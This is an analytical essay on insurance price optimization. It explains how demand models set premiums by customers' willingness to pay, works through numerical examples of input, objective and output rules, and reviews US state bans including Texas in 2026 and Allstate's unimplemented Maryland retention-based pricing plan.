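# Insurance bans on price optimization and gender pricing, and what they show about constraining commercial AI

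## How insurers set prices and what price optimization adds

Price optimization in insurance means setting premiums with a model of how customers respond to price, as well as a model of what they will cost. Two people with the same expected claims may then pay different premiums because only one of them would leave over a price rise. Retailers and travel companies priced this way before insurers did, but insurers face a legal problem that hotels do not. The *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015), from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, reports that almost every state forbids "unfairly discriminatory" premiums. In the association's model laws, this term means price differences that fail to reflect differences in expected losses and expenses.

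Over the past fifteen years, courts and regulators have restricted price optimization and barred insurers from using some personal characteristics to calculate premiums. In 2011 the European Union's highest court ended the exemption that had let insurers price by gender. In 2014 Maryland became the first American state to act explicitly against price optimization, and others followed. Since 2022 British insurers have not been allowed to quote a renewing home or motor customer more than they would quote the same person as a new customer. These rules constrain firms that use statistical software to search for profitable prices. They therefore bear on whether a law can stop a profit-seeking commercial AI system from using certain information or pursuing certain aims, or whether the system reaches much the same prices by other means.

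### From claims records to a cost-based price

An insurer begins with records of past policies and claims. From these its actuaries usually estimate two things for each kind of customer: how many claims to expect in a year, and how much an average claim costs. Multiplied together, they give the expected claims cost. The standard tool is a generalized linear model, a type of regression that insurers tend to set up so that each customer characteristic multiplies the result by some number. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *Still No Consensus On Price Optimization In Calif* (2016), describes the arithmetic. The insurer sets a base rate for a whole group of policyholders, then multiplies it by a "relativity" for each rating factor, such as age, location or driving history. (Many American documents use "rating factor" for the number as well as for the characteristic.)

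Suppose the base is £250 a year in expected claims, the relativity for a city address is 1.5, and the relativity for a clean driving record is 0.8. A city driver with a clean record then has expected claims of £250 × 1.5 × 0.8 = £300. Administration, commission and other expenses add £100, so the policy costs the insurer £400. If the standard margin is £20, the cost-based price is £420 for everyone whose policy costs £400.

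Actuaries call the price produced by the risk model the indicated price. The insurer often charges a different one, known as the selected price. According to the NAIC, insurers used to rely largely on judgment to decide how close they could get to the indicated price without losing too many policyholders, and they did this for broad groups, such as everyone in a rating territory. Price optimization replaces that judgment with measurement and works in much finer detail. The practice was already common by 2013, at least according to a survey of 73 major insurers by Earnix, which sells optimization software. Of those insurers, 55 percent considered customers' price elasticity, and 45 percent of the large ones used some form of optimization.

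The Financial Conduct Authority's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), a study of British insurers, divides the price of home and motor insurance into expected claims, expenses and a margin. Most firms in the sample set the margin customer by customer, and only one applied a uniform margin to all its business. *Supervisory statement on differential pricing practices in non-life insurance lines of business* (2023), from the European Union's insurance authority, EIOPA, describes a similar process. Insurers start with a tariff for risk and adjust it for the cost of service, and some then adjust it again for the customer's price elasticity, propensity to shop around or likely purchases of other products. EIOPA had earlier called this last adjustment "price optimisation" but dropped the term because optimizing a process sounds like a good thing.

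### What a demand model changes

A demand model estimates the chance that a customer buys or renews at a given price. The insurer fits it to records of past offers, which show the price, what the insurer knew about the customer, and whether the customer accepted. British firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that they run separate models for new quotes and renewals, and that they keep both current by making small price changes and watching the response. Price elasticity is how strongly the chance of buying or renewing falls as the price rises. *Price Optimisation for New Business* (2017) gives each customer a separate elasticity, so the same percentage increase can stop one customer from buying and barely change another's chance of buying.

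With both models in hand, the insurer has a different problem to solve. It now looks for the price p that maximizes

(p − cost) × (chance of renewal at p).

Raising the price p earns more from a customer who stays but makes the customer less likely to stay. One approach is to estimate demand first and then search for the best price, which Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich (2026) call "predict-then-optimize" in *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation*. Other researchers train reinforcement learning systems, which learn from the rewards that follow their choices, to do the same task.

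Take two customers whose policies each cost £400. One shops around and the other tends to stay. Their chances of renewing follow logistic curves, which run smoothly from near 1 at low prices to near 0 at high ones:

- shopper: 1 / (1 + exp(−(10 − 0.02p)))
- loyal customer: 1 / (1 + exp(−(6 − 0.01p)))

At the cost-based price of £420, the two customers are similarly likely to renew, with a chance of 83 percent for the shopper and 86 percent for the loyal customer. But raising the premium by £10 lowers the shopper's chance of renewing by about 3 percentage points and the loyal customer's by a little over 1 point.

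The most profitable price for the shopper is £500. At that price the chance of renewal is one half, so charging another £1 would bring in 50p on average. It would also cut the chance of renewal by half a percentage point, which loses the same 50p on a margin of £100. For the loyal customer the most profitable price is £600, where the chance of renewal is also one half but the margin is £200. Expected profit is £50 from the shopper and £100 from the loyal customer, £150 in all. The loyal customer pays £100 more, although the two are equally risky.

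If the insurer must charge both customers the same price but can choose that price freely, its most profitable choice is about £545, for an expected profit of about £134. The shopper pays £45 more than before and the loyal customer £55 less. The shopper's chance of renewing drops from 50 percent to 29 percent, and the loyal customer's rises to 63 percent. So a ban on separate prices leaves the insurer worse off, along with the customers who had been getting a better deal by shopping around.

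Towers Watson, a consultancy that sells optimization software, told the NAIC that its demand models estimate how likely a customer is to renew or accept a quote, not which customers shop more or less. That description is fair, but the distinction makes little difference. An insurer that knows the chance of renewal at every price also knows how fast that chance falls as the price rises, and the optimal price depends on that rate.

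In practice, firms may aim for growth or retention instead of profit, and many calculate a customer's value over several years, including income from add-ons and credit. Most of the British firms also capped how far an individual's price could rise above cost. These choices change the prices, but as long as the demand model affects the price, customers who cost the same to insure can be charged different premiums.

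### How a permitted variable brings the difference back

Suppose a law forbids an insurer to use any record of a customer's shopping habits but lets it know whether the policy renews automatically. Suppose also that half its customers are loyal and half shop around, and that 80 percent of the loyal customers have automatic renewal, compared with 20 percent of the shoppers. Even if nobody at the firm is looking for a way around the law, the insurer fits its demand model to the permitted data, finds that people on automatic renewal respond less to price, and optimizes the price for each group.

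The most profitable prices are about £584 with automatic renewal and £513 without. Some loyal customers don't renew automatically and some shoppers do, so loyal customers pay £570 on average and shoppers pay £527. Expected profit is about £141 per pair of customers, so the insurer recovers roughly two-fifths of what it lost when it had to charge a single price. If automatic renewal matched loyalty perfectly, the prices would return to £600 and £500 and the insurer would recover the full loss.

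Variables that correlate with loyalty are easy to find. The Financial Conduct Authority's earlier review of home insurance, *Pricing practices in the retail general insurance sector* (2018), reported that customers over 65, customers who paid monthly and customers on automatic renewal tended to have been with their insurer longer and to pay higher margins. The 2019 study found that firms used automatic renewal, browser type, time of day, policyholder age and whether the property had a smoke detector to help set final prices or margins. The last two also help predict claims, so a regulator that removed every variable correlated with loyalty would also remove part of the risk model.

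Grari and Detyniecki (2024), both at the insurer AXA, point out in *OptiGrad* that most work on fairness in insurance corrects only the expected claims cost, and that the profit layer added on top can bring the bias back. They tested this on a partly synthetic set of about 46,000 car insurance quotes, leaving age out of the models and measuring how far the optimized prices still depended on it. The dependence was strongest when they tuned the system for especially few or especially many sales and weaker in between, so a purely commercial setting changed how closely prices followed age, even though no model included it.

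To reduce the dependence, they penalized it in the final price. The strongest penalty cut the dependence on age from 0.15 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (independence) to 1 (complete dependence). The trade-off between profit and sales stayed about the same except under that strongest penalty. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single dataset, and the method requires the insurer to hold data on the characteristic it is not allowed to use in pricing.

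### Individual and ratebook optimization

The two-customer example shows individual optimization, in which the insurer calculates a price for each policy from that customer's cost and demand. Some British insurers were doing this by 2016. American insurers generally have to file a rating plan with the state, and according to Carlton Fields, they have more often used "ratebook" optimization, in which the software keeps the same rating factors but adjusts their relativities. The NAIC also describes a hybrid, in which the insurer keeps the cost-based plan and adds one new factor derived from the demand model.

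An insurer can optimize a ratebook in two ways. It can optimize each customer's price individually and then fit a set of relativities that approximates those prices, or it can search directly for the most profitable relativities. Grari and Detyniecki compared the two and found that the first did clearly worse, because some of the profit is lost in the approximation. The direct method did about as well as individual optimization on the training data, where the two could be compared. A ratebook with enough rating factors can therefore target prices fairly precisely.

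The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, defended ratebook optimization by arguing that it never charges different premiums to people with the same risk profile. This is true largely by definition, because the NAIC uses "risk profile" to mean the set of characteristics in the insurer's own rating plan. If that plan included automatic renewal, the indicated relativity for it would be 1.00, since both groups of customers cost £400. A ratebook optimizer would instead select a relativity of about 1.14, producing the same prices of £513 and £584 as before. Customers with the same profile would all pay the same price, but those who renew automatically would pay £71 more than others who cost the same to insure.

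Carlton Fields offers a better defense. Actuaries can't estimate a relativity exactly, so the claims data justify a range of values for each one, and an insurer that picks any value in that range is still charging a cost-based price. The wider the range, the more freedom this gives the insurer. Critics reply that an insurer can divide its customers into many small groups, where there is little claims data and the range is wide, and then pick a value for each group based on willingness to pay. With enough small groups, ratebook optimization comes close to individual pricing.

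### The method at work on Dutch car insurance

Verschuren (2022), in *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets*, applied these ideas to a large Dutch insurer's records from 2017 to 2019. The data and tools are older than today's AI systems, but the study carries out the whole procedure on real renewals. After Verschuren removed extreme cases, 71,522 renewals remained, and customers cancelled about 29 percent of them. The price changes offered ranged from a 9 percent cut to a 27 percent increase. The data also included the premiums of six large competitors, which earlier studies had lacked.

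The insurer tended to charge risky customers more, and those customers may also respond differently to price, so a plain comparison of large and small increases would mix the effect of price with the effect of risk. Verschuren addressed this with the propensity score, the probability that a customer with given characteristics would receive a given price change. Customers with similar scores but different actual changes can stand in for one another. In one version, Verschuren sorted the changes into five bands and, for each band a customer had not received, drew likely responses from the ten closest matches who had. The other version treated the change as a continuous quantity and modeled cancellations with XGBoost, an algorithm that adds together many small decision trees. Both versions assume that no unrecorded characteristic influenced both the price change and the customer's response.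 This assumption can't be tested, but Verschuren thought it likely to hold because the insurer had set the changes from recorded risk data.

Cancellations reacted strongly and irregularly to small price changes rather than rising smoothly with price. The study's explanation is that an insurer has to notify customers of any change, and the notice prompts some of them to compare prices, so people respond more to the fact of a change than to its size. Insurers use the phrase "let sleeping dogs lie" for the resulting strategy of leaving a premium alone unless the change is worth the attention it will attract. Customers whose policies were already among the cheapest on the market were more likely to leave, probably because they had found those policies by shopping around.

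Verschuren then searched for the price changes that would maximize the sum of (premium − expenses) × (chance of staying), while capping the overall cancellation rate. With five bands, expected profit was up to 19.63 percent higher than the insurer's actual profit, with no increase in cancellations. With continuous price changes, the gain was up to 102.07 percent, and the cancellation rate fell to 19.65 percent. Over three successive renewals, the best plan was slightly restrained at first, to avoid driving customers to competitors, and raised prices more later. It seemed to focus on customers who were less sensitive to price and not too expensive to insure.

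The doubling of profit deserves some suspicion because no insurer charged these prices and the objective leaves out any reaction from the six competitors. The same records gave either a gain of a fifth or a doubling, depending on the modeling choices. Günther and colleagues warn more generally that errors in a demand model carry through into the optimization and inflate the revenue estimate. A search for the most profitable price will favor prices at which the model happens to overestimate how many customers stay. The gain of a fifth is easier to believe and still large enough to explain why insurers wanted the method.

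### Three kinds of rule

A regulator can intervene at three points in this process. An input rule says which data the insurer may use. An objective rule says what the price may aim at. An output rule says how the resulting prices must relate to each other. Applied to the two customers who each cost £400, they lead to very different places:

| Rule | Shopper pays | Loyal customer pays | Expected profit |
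|---|---|---|---|
| None | £500 | £600 | £150 |
| Input rule: no data on shopping habits, automatic renewal still permitted | £527 on average | £570 on average | £141 |
| Output rule: equal prices for equal cost | £545 | £545 | £134 |
| Objective rule: cost plus a standard £20 | £420 | £420 | £34 |

The European ban on pricing by gender is an input rule. To enforce an input rule, a supervisor must be able to see every variable in every model that affects the price, including the demand model. That is enough to catch direct use of the forbidden data. To catch a proxy, the supervisor also needs to know which customers have the forbidden characteristic, to check whether prices still vary with it.

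American states that told insurers to stop pricing on willingness to pay were mostly writing rules about the insurer's objective. To enforce such a rule, a supervisor must be able to compare the indicated price with the selected one and see what the insurer's software maximizes. The NAIC suggested that states ask insurers for this information, along with the current price and any constraints on the model. It also admitted that regulators did not then have the data to evaluate most insurers' models independently. A rule about the objective reduces the insurer's profit most in this example, so it gives the insurer the strongest reason to describe a commercial adjustment as actuarial judgment.

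The British renewal rule is an output rule. Its supervisor must be able to see the prices that comparable customers receive, but largely does not need the model that produced them. The rule does not limit the level of those prices. The two customers in the table pay the same £545, which is £125 above the cost-based price, and the insurer can still use its demand model to choose that figure.

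## Why US states banned price optimization

American regulators banned price optimization mostly without new legislation. They relied on an existing standard in nearly every state that rates for personal insurance may not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The Texas *Insurance Code* defines each term. A rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high long-term profit for the coverage provided. It is inadequate if it can't sustain projected losses and expenses and its continued use threatens the insurer's solvency or competition in the market. It is unfairly discriminatory if it departs from sound actuarial principles, lacks a reasonable relationship to the losses and expenses expected from different risks, or depends even partly on race, creed, color, ethnicity or national origin.

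The case against price optimization rested on the ban on unfair discrimination, which concerns differences between premiums. The bans on excessive and inadequate rates concern the level of premiums, and an insurer can optimize without raising its average premium if it charges loyal customers more and shoppers less. A regulator who looked only at overall profit might therefore find nothing to object to. The law lets premiums differ when expected losses and expenses differ, but a customer's readiness to leave over a price rise is neither a loss nor an expense. So if two customers would cost the insurer the same, and one pays more because that customer is less likely to leave, the difference has no lawful basis.

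Expenses are unlikely to explain the higher premiums that a demand model usually sets for loyal customers. Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026) accepts that it would be fair to charge customers with identical risks different premiums if they cost different amounts to serve. But an insurer has usually already paid the cost of winning a loyal customer, so premiums based on expenses would tend to be lower for loyal customers.

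The statutes are looser than this argument, though. Texas law requires only a "reasonable relationship" to cost, and the NAIC's model laws require price differences to reflect costs "equitably" and "after allowing for practical limitations". Much of the later dispute was about how much judgment this wording allows.

### The first bulletins

In Earnix's 2013 survey, 45 percent of large insurers already used some form of price optimization, and another 29 percent of all companies surveyed planned to start. Yet state regulators told the NAIC that they had received few filings that identified the practice. The NAIC suggested that either insurers were not disclosing it clearly or they were using it in ways that fell outside the rating plans they had to file.

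Maryland acted first. In Bulletin 14-23, issued on October 31, 2014, its regulators told insurers that varying premiums on anything other than risk of loss violated the existing insurance code, and cited a 1997 state court decision in support. According to Insurance Journal, they gave the example of a model that considered whether a policyholder had ever complained to the insurer. A complaint suggested that the policyholder would not accept an increase, so someone who had complained could pay less than someone with the same risk who had not. Few people would mistake a record of complaints for a measure of risk, but many other variables in a demand model are harder to classify.

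Other states soon followed Maryland. *The Use of Price Optimization in Insurance Ratemaking*, by Kaminski Leduc, a legislative attorney in Connecticut, lists the dates. Ohio issued its bulletin in January 2015, California in February, Florida in May, Vermont in June, and Washington and Indiana in July. Pennsylvania, Maine and the District of Columbia acted within four days of one another in August. Montana and Rhode Island followed in September and Delaware in October. Most of these regulators gave the same reason as Maryland, that willingness to pay is not a risk of loss.

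Colorado acted in November and Connecticut in December. Insurance Journal (2015) counted Connecticut as the 16th jurisdiction to ban the practice, with Minnesota also on the list. Higher totals today include later bans, such as Missouri's, which Adriano counted as the 17th in *Yet another state moves to ban price optimization*. Some also include New York, which is a mistake if it is based on what the state did in 2015. That March, its insurance department wrote to insurers to ask how they used price optimization so that it could study the practice, but it did not tell them to stop.

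Colorado gave insurers that used price optimization 90 days to submit new rates, according to Insurance Journal's *Colorado Commissioner’s Ban on Price Optimization Hailed by Consumer Groups* (2015). Connecticut allowed 60 days and threatened to discipline insurers that failed to disclose their use of it, according to United Policyholders' *Connecticut bans use of price optimization for insurance rates*. Both states relied on insurers to disclose the practice themselves, which few had done over the previous several years.

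### The search for a definition

The NAIC began studying price optimization in late 2013 and published its white paper in November 2015. By then, more than a dozen jurisdictions had acted. The NAIC found no widely accepted definition of the term. Definitions differed on whether it meant a technique or a result.

Actuaries and software companies described price optimization as a technique, while Ohio's regulators and a consumer group described it by its result. The Casualty Actuarial Society defined it as adding quantitative models of customer demand to the traditional models of loss. The American Academy of Actuaries described it as a way of getting from cost-based rates to final prices to meet some business objective. Ohio's regulators described it as varying premiums based on factors unrelated to risk, in order to charge each customer the most the market will bear. The Consumer Federation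 of America similarly defined it as setting premiums by the most a consumer is willing to pay.

A rule built on either definition has a gap. If price optimization is a technique, a ban covers an insurer that uses the software only to soften premium increases, but misses one whose managers overcharge loyal customers on a hunch. If it means charging each customer the maximum, an insurer can truthfully say it never does that when its software adjusts relativities for broad classes or stops well short of the most profitable price, even though its premiums still depend on who is likely to leave.

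The Consumer Federation of America wanted the NAIC to give the states a single recommendation. "Ban this illegal practice," urged its insurance director, J. Robert Hunter (Consumer Federation of America, 2015). The NAIC instead gave regulators a range of options, but it did recommend a test based on results. As the Consumer Federation of America (2018) described it, customers with the same risk profile should pay the same premium for the same coverage. Connecticut's commissioner went further and ruled out using particular data, namely how likely a customer is to shop around or complain about rates. She described her department's action as consistent with the NAIC's white paper.

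One of the NAIC's options was to limit how far an insurer could depart from its indicated prices. A state might require every selected price to move from the customer's current price toward the indicated one without passing it. Insurers could still use demand models to set prices within that range. Suppose two customers each pay $900 and the indicated premium for both is $1,200. The insurer could raise the loyal customer's premium to $1,200 and the shopper's to $950. Both premiums comply, but the customers now pay different amounts because of a demand model. The NAIC also suggested that states could require price differences to stay cost-based, which would rule this out, or bar variables that measure retention, which would not if the insurer used a proxy instead.

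### Caps and small rating cells

Several of the state bulletins allow insurers to cap premium changes for a group and to divide customers into many small rating cells. A rating cell is one combination of rating factors, such as drivers aged 40 to 45 with a clean record in a certain district. Both practices have ordinary uses, but they make it hard to say exactly what is banned.

Capping limits how much a premium can change at one renewal. The NAIC says the practice is widespread, and that insurers usually use it temporarily when they overhaul a rating plan, with the full premium taking effect within three renewals. Suppose a new plan sets a premium of $1,200 for a customer who now pays $900. Under a 10 percent cap, the customer pays $990, then $1,089, then $1,198. A new customer with the same risk pays $1,200 from the start. Customers with equal risk therefore pay different premiums for a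 while, which the same-profile test would forbid if read literally.

A uniform cap on premium increases does not depend on willingness to pay. But the insurer chooses the size of the cap and may choose which groups it covers. If it uses a demand model to set a 5 percent cap for a group that tends to leave and a 15 percent cap for a group that tends to stay, willingness to pay affects premiums again. A cap on decreases can have the same effect by keeping loyal customers' premiums above the price calculated by the risk model.

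Price adjustments are also hard to check when cells are small. Five characteristics with ten levels each make 100,000 cells. An insurer with half a million customers would have an average of five per cell, and if one customer in twenty makes a claim each year, the average cell would produce one claim every four years. That is too little data for an insurer to justify an adjustment to a single cell's price, or for a regulator to refute it. The same-profile test doesn't help, because it compares customers only within a cell. The NAIC recognized this problem and suggested that states could set a minimum class size for optimization, which would address it more directly than a general instruction to price on risk.

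### The industry's case and the replies

Insurers' main defense was that they had always used judgment to set prices, and regulators had long accepted some of it. Insurance Journal suggests that even today a customer may get a discount because an agent pleads for one rather than because the risk is low. If it is lawful to base prices on a manager's guess about how much customers in a territory will pay, it seems odd to ban measuring that more accurately.

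The Consumer Federation of America replied that optimization adds a systematic component to premiums that is unrelated to expected costs. Software also adjusts prices in much finer detail than managers did. The industry's argument shows that the old prices were not based purely on cost, but that isn't a reason to think the new ones are lawful.

Insurers also argued that optimization spares customers sudden increases. When an insurer re-estimates its risk model, many small changes can combine into a large change for an individual, and the Casualty Actuarial Society thought optimization could limit this. The consumer group answered that there was no evidence of this benefit and that insurers had chosen rates below the indicated ones for decades without the software. The consumer group's argument is stronger, since a uniform cap on increases also smooths them and needs no demand model.

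The hardest point to settle was whether competition would protect customers. Robert Hartwig, then president of the industry-backed Insurance Information Institute, argued in Insurance Journal's *States Probing Insurers’ Use of Price Optimization in Rating* (2015) that more data leads to accurate, competitive prices. On this view, a customer who pays too much can switch insurers. But demand models are good at identifying customers who won't switch. Those customers can't easily go without insurance either, because most American drivers must buy car insurance and anyone with a mortgage must insure the home.

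The two sides also disagreed about who those customers are. Consumer advocates expected low-income and minority customers to lose most. Hartwig cited a poll in which 68 percent of people earning under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, against 61 percent of those earning over $100,000. But in a study by the Insurance Research Council, households earning under $20,000 were less likely to have shopped in the past 12 months than those earning $100,000 or more, at 21 percent against 26 percent. The second measure is more relevant at renewal, because someone who compared prices years ago may not have looked since. Still, the gap is small, and Black respondents were the most likely of any racial or ethnic group to have shopped, at 33 percent. These figures give only weak support to the claim about low-income customers and don't support a general claim about minority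 customers.

Hartwig also said that insurers analyze groups rather than individuals, and predicted that the new rules would not change how they do business. These statements are hard to reconcile with the Earnix survey unless the rules covered only individual optimization, not ratebook optimization. Insurers did argue that the criticisms applied only to individual optimization.

The actuaries' own principles became part of the dispute. Since 1988 the Casualty Actuarial Society had defined a rate as an estimate of expected future costs, and regulators used this definition to explain what unfair discrimination meant. In 2013 an official of the NAIC's actuarial task force objected to a draft revision that seemed to allow "market driven ratemaking". The society rescinded three of the principles in December 2020, saying that later actuarial standards largely duplicated them. The consumer group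 saw this as an attempt to clear the way for price optimization, according to Claims Journal's *Consumer Watchdog Urges Tougher US Oversight of Insurance Costs, Discrimination* (2021). The change matters in a state like Texas, whose law refers to "sound actuarial principles", but it doesn't affect Texas's separate requirement that rates bear a reasonable relationship to losses and expenses.

### Texas in 2026

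Texas banned price optimization in 2026, more than a decade after Maryland. On August 24, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's insurance department to ban the practice by bulletin, as part of a plan to reduce the cost of home and car insurance. The department issued Bulletin B-0007-26 about a week later. Abbott announced it on September 1, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas Insurers Warned Against Illegal 'Price Optimization' Practices* (2026). He noted that the average homeowner's premium had risen 79 percent in six years, but did not estimate how much price optimization had contributed.

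Texas officials have described the banned practice in several ways. The governor's order, as summarized in Foley's *Governor Abbott Directs the Texas Department of Insurance to Address Rising Property*, referred to the use of personal data unrelated to the insured risk, which is a rule about inputs. In *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026), the Texas Department of Insurance told insurers not to set rates using factors other than risk, and gave the example of charging long-term customers more because they seem less likely to shop around. "Insurance is about pricing risk, not pricing the customer," Commissioner Amanda Crawford said. The governor's later statement, printed in Lollar's *Governor Abbott Reminds Insurers Of Price Optimization Ban Under Texas Law* (2026), also allows premiums to reflect the company's expenses, as the statute does.

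According to *Texas price optimization is unfairly discriminatory* (Sugrim, 2026), the bulletin acknowledges that the term has no universally accepted definition. It then treats any case in which two customers with the same risk profile pay different premiums as unfair discrimination. This output rule is the broadest of the Texas formulations. Read literally, it would prohibit such differences whether they came from an algorithm, a manager's hunch or an ordinary cap on premium increases.

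The department presented the ban as a reminder of existing law, so it has no future start date. The statutory test for home and car insurance took effect in 2007, and the Texas Legislature applied the same test to rates across the insurance code from 2009. The 2009 change is consistent with the governor's statement that the ban covers every product the department regulates, although the department's announcement mentions only home and car insurance. The governor promised enforcement against companies that fail to comply, but insurers can generally start using a rate in Texas on the day they file it, so the department may have to find violations after customers have begun paying.

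An insurer could contest the bulletin by citing the insurance code. One of the code's stated purposes is to promote rates that respond to competition, and the code directs insurers to consider any other factors they find relevant, unless the commissioner has disallowed them. The department could answer that the bulletin is such a disallowance, and that the same section still forbids unfair discrimination. The department's reading seems more natural, but a court would have to settle it.

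A more practical weakness is that many variables clearly correlate with risk but reveal more about customers' loyalty than about their claims. These variables would pass the audit that Foley, a law firm, recommended to its clients, which checks that every factor in a pricing algorithm has a clear correlation with risk. To detect the problem, the Texas Department of Insurance would need to compare how much each factor changes the premium with how much of a change the claims data support. The department can demand records, and in a separate bulletin in June 2026 it told companies that decisions made with AI must meet the same standards on unfair discrimination as any others.

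### States without a rule

The Consumer Federation of America urged other states to follow Texas, and at least one has since acted. In early December, Rabb (2026) reported in *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* that West Virginia's commissioner had warned about price optimization without explaining why she was acting a decade after other states.

In February, Insurance Journal had counted at least 18 states, plus the District of Columbia, that had acted against price optimization, apparently including New York. Removing New York and adding Texas and West Virginia gives about 19 states, leaving roughly 30 with no explicit rule. After Consumer Reports investigated an Allstate pricing plan in Maryland, its *CR letter calling on state insurance commissioners to condemn “price optimization”* went to states that had not acted, including Alabama, Arizona, Arkansas, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho,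 Illinois, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana and Massachusetts. One or two may have acted since. Hunter told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution in 2015 that Georgia's commissioner had never answered several letters on the subject.

Price optimization can be illegal even in a state that hasn't issued a bulletin against it. Some regulators told the NAIC that they saw no need for a bulletin because their rating laws already dealt with the practice. But when the NAIC published its white paper, Illinois applied the standard on unfair discrimination only to workers' compensation and medical liability insurance, and Kentucky applied it only where the market was not competitive. Regulators in those states therefore had fewer legal grounds to act against an insurer that charged loyal drivers more.

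## Allstate's retention model and the disputes over it

The most detailed public record of an American insurer trying to base prices on customer loyalty comes from an Allstate plan that never took effect. In 2013 Allstate asked Maryland to approve new car insurance rates. State regulators wanted more information, so in 2014 the company added the prices of 92,792 individual policies, data that insurers usually keep confidential as a trade secret. The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, analyzed these records with Consumer Reports and published the results in February 2020. The two organizations reviewed hundreds of Allstate filings and found no other with data this detailed.

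### How the Maryland plan set a price

Allstate had built a new risk model, which it considered more accurate than its old one. A customer's current premium was what they were paying for six months of cover, calculated with the old model. Their indicated premium was the price under the new model. One 36-year-old man, for example, had a current premium of more than $7,500 and an indicated premium of about $3,750.

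Allstate said it wanted to avoid "extreme premium changes" that might drive customers to other insurers. So it calculated a third price, the selected premium, using a personal factor that it called Complementary Group Rating, or CGR. This factor depended partly on two retention models, which are demand models for existing customers. One estimated how likely a customer was to renew after getting a renewal letter, and the other estimated how likely a customer who had renewed was to leave before the policy ran out.

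The renewal model had 38 inputs. Some, such as the age of the youngest driver and the number of vehicles, also help predict claims. Others mainly describe the customer's dealings with the company, such as the number of past renewals, the last three premium changes, the payment method and any increases in the customer's home insurance. The model also included the expected change in premium, so Allstate could estimate how an increase would affect the chance of renewal. In a 2015 letter to Louisiana's regulators, Allstate said the models estimated a customer's "propensity to retain in reaction to rate changes".

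Allstate assigned the personal factor based on zip code, years with a previous insurer, and the sex and birthdate of the oldest driver on the policy. The table of factors was 1,101 pages long. Its values ran from 0.1066, which would cut a price by 89 percent, to 9.3823, which would multiply it by more than nine.

Using birthdates makes this close to individual pricing. Allstate filed a similar plan in Wisconsin, and Consumer Federation of America's *Smoking Gun Reveals Allstate’s Illegal Auto Insurance Pricing Scheme* (2014) pointed out that someone born on January 12, 1968 would pay 30 percent more than someone born on April 9 of that year. A three-month age difference can hardly change expected claims by that much, but a factor this specific can carry over a customer's old premium or predicted loyalty. It also leaves few customers to compare in the same-profile test.

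### What the policy records showed

The analysts excluded 70 policies whose zip codes were missing from their census data. For the other 92,722, they ran a regression that predicted the selected premium from the current premium and the indicated premium, which reflected Allstate's own best estimate of the customer's risk. An extra dollar of current premium added 94 cents to the selected premium, while an extra dollar of indicated premium added only 12 cents. So two customers with the same indicated premium but current premiums $100 apart would still have paid about $94 apart under the plan.

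The regression fitted most customers closely, but one cluster stood out, all of them with increases of more than 9.5 percent. The analysts then sorted everyone into three groups:

| Group | Policies | Change needed to reach the indicated premium | Change under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount or no change | 48,700 | median cut of $150 | cut of 0.5 percent at most |
| Small increase | 42,191 | median increase of 21.8 percent | increase of up to about 5 percent |
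| Large increase | 1,831 | generally $381 or more | increase of 9.5 to 20 percent |

To find out what separated the groups, they trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Its inputs were the current premium, the gap between the current and indicated premiums, the driver's age and sex, years with a previous insurer, and the income and racial makeup of the zip code. They trained the tree on 80 percent of the policies and limited it to three levels of questions. It put 99.69 percent of the remaining policies in the right group, including 356 of the 366 with large increases.

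Nearly all the large increases went to customers who were already paying at least $1,883.97, more than twice the median premium, and were due an increase of $381 or more. For almost everyone else who was due an increase, the limit was 5.02 percent. However, 200 customers who met both conditions still got only about 5 percent, and most of them were paying within $100 of the $1,883.97 threshold.

Results this simple are odd for a system with dozens of inputs. The retention models, which used current premium as an input, may have predicted that customers with high premiums would tolerate paying more. Or Allstate may have set different caps by hand for different premium levels. The records can't show which explanation is right, because they contain each customer's prices but not the models' predictions.

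The plan would have given two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County very different increases in a single renewal, although they needed nearly the same increase to reach their indicated premiums, 21.7 percent for one and 21.8 percent for the other. The first man's premium would have risen 20.0 percent, from $2,617.42 to $3,139.87, taking him 92 percent of the way to his indicated premium. The second man's would have risen 4.8 percent, from $814.48 to $853.65, taking him 22 percent of the way.

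The plan treated people differently even when their premiums were the same dollar amount below the indicated premium. The Markup found two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County who each needed an increase of about $1,166 to reach it. The woman paying $3,611 would have paid $706 more, and the woman paying $1,885 would have paid $86 more. This weakens a possible defense of the plan, that the expensive policy was further below its indicated premium in dollars.

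The Markup said the plan amounted to a "suckers list" of big spenders. That seems too strong for the customers with large increases in these examples, who would still have paid slightly less than the new risk model called for, but much more accurate for the customers who were due a discount. They were paying $218.47 too much on average, by Allstate's own calculation, and the plan would have given them an average discount of $2.46. One customer was paying $6,149.75, had an indicated premium of $1,795.52, and would have saved $5.83. A hundred customers who were due a discount would have received none. Altogether, the missing discounts came to more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

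At $2.46 per renewal, the average customer due a discount would have needed 89 renewals, or about 44 years, to receive it in full, instead of the usual three renewals. A demand model gives an insurer a reason to phase in discounts this slowly. Most customers who have been paying too much will renew even without a discount, so a large one costs the insurer a lot of revenue and keeps few extra customers.

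### Who would have paid more

Customers aged 41 to 62 were the most likely to get a large increase, probably because they had the highest median premiums. Men also had more than their share of large increases. Only 11 of these men were under 25, so the higher premiums that young men tend to pay don't explain the difference. Zip codes where at least 75 percent of residents were nonwhite also had more than their share of large increases, while those where less than 25 percent were nonwhite had less than their share. Older customers lost out mainly on discounts. About 70 percent of those aged 63 or over were due a discount, with a median of $163.79, but the median discount under the plan was $1.64.

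None of this shows that Allstate was targeting anyone by race. The racial data came from census figures for whole zip codes, not from customers, and the differences may reflect who was already paying the most. The filing also didn't give the number of drivers on each policy. Middle-aged parents who insure teenage children pay high premiums, which could explain part of the difference by age. Still, a plan that carries forward 94 cents of every dollar in the old premiums will also carry forward most of any inequality in them.

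Allstate called the reporting on the Maryland plan "inaccurate and misleading" because the plan was never used, but it raised no specific objection to the statistics. The company says it varies its models by state, so the thresholds found in Maryland may not apply elsewhere.

### Rejections, withdrawals and a new name

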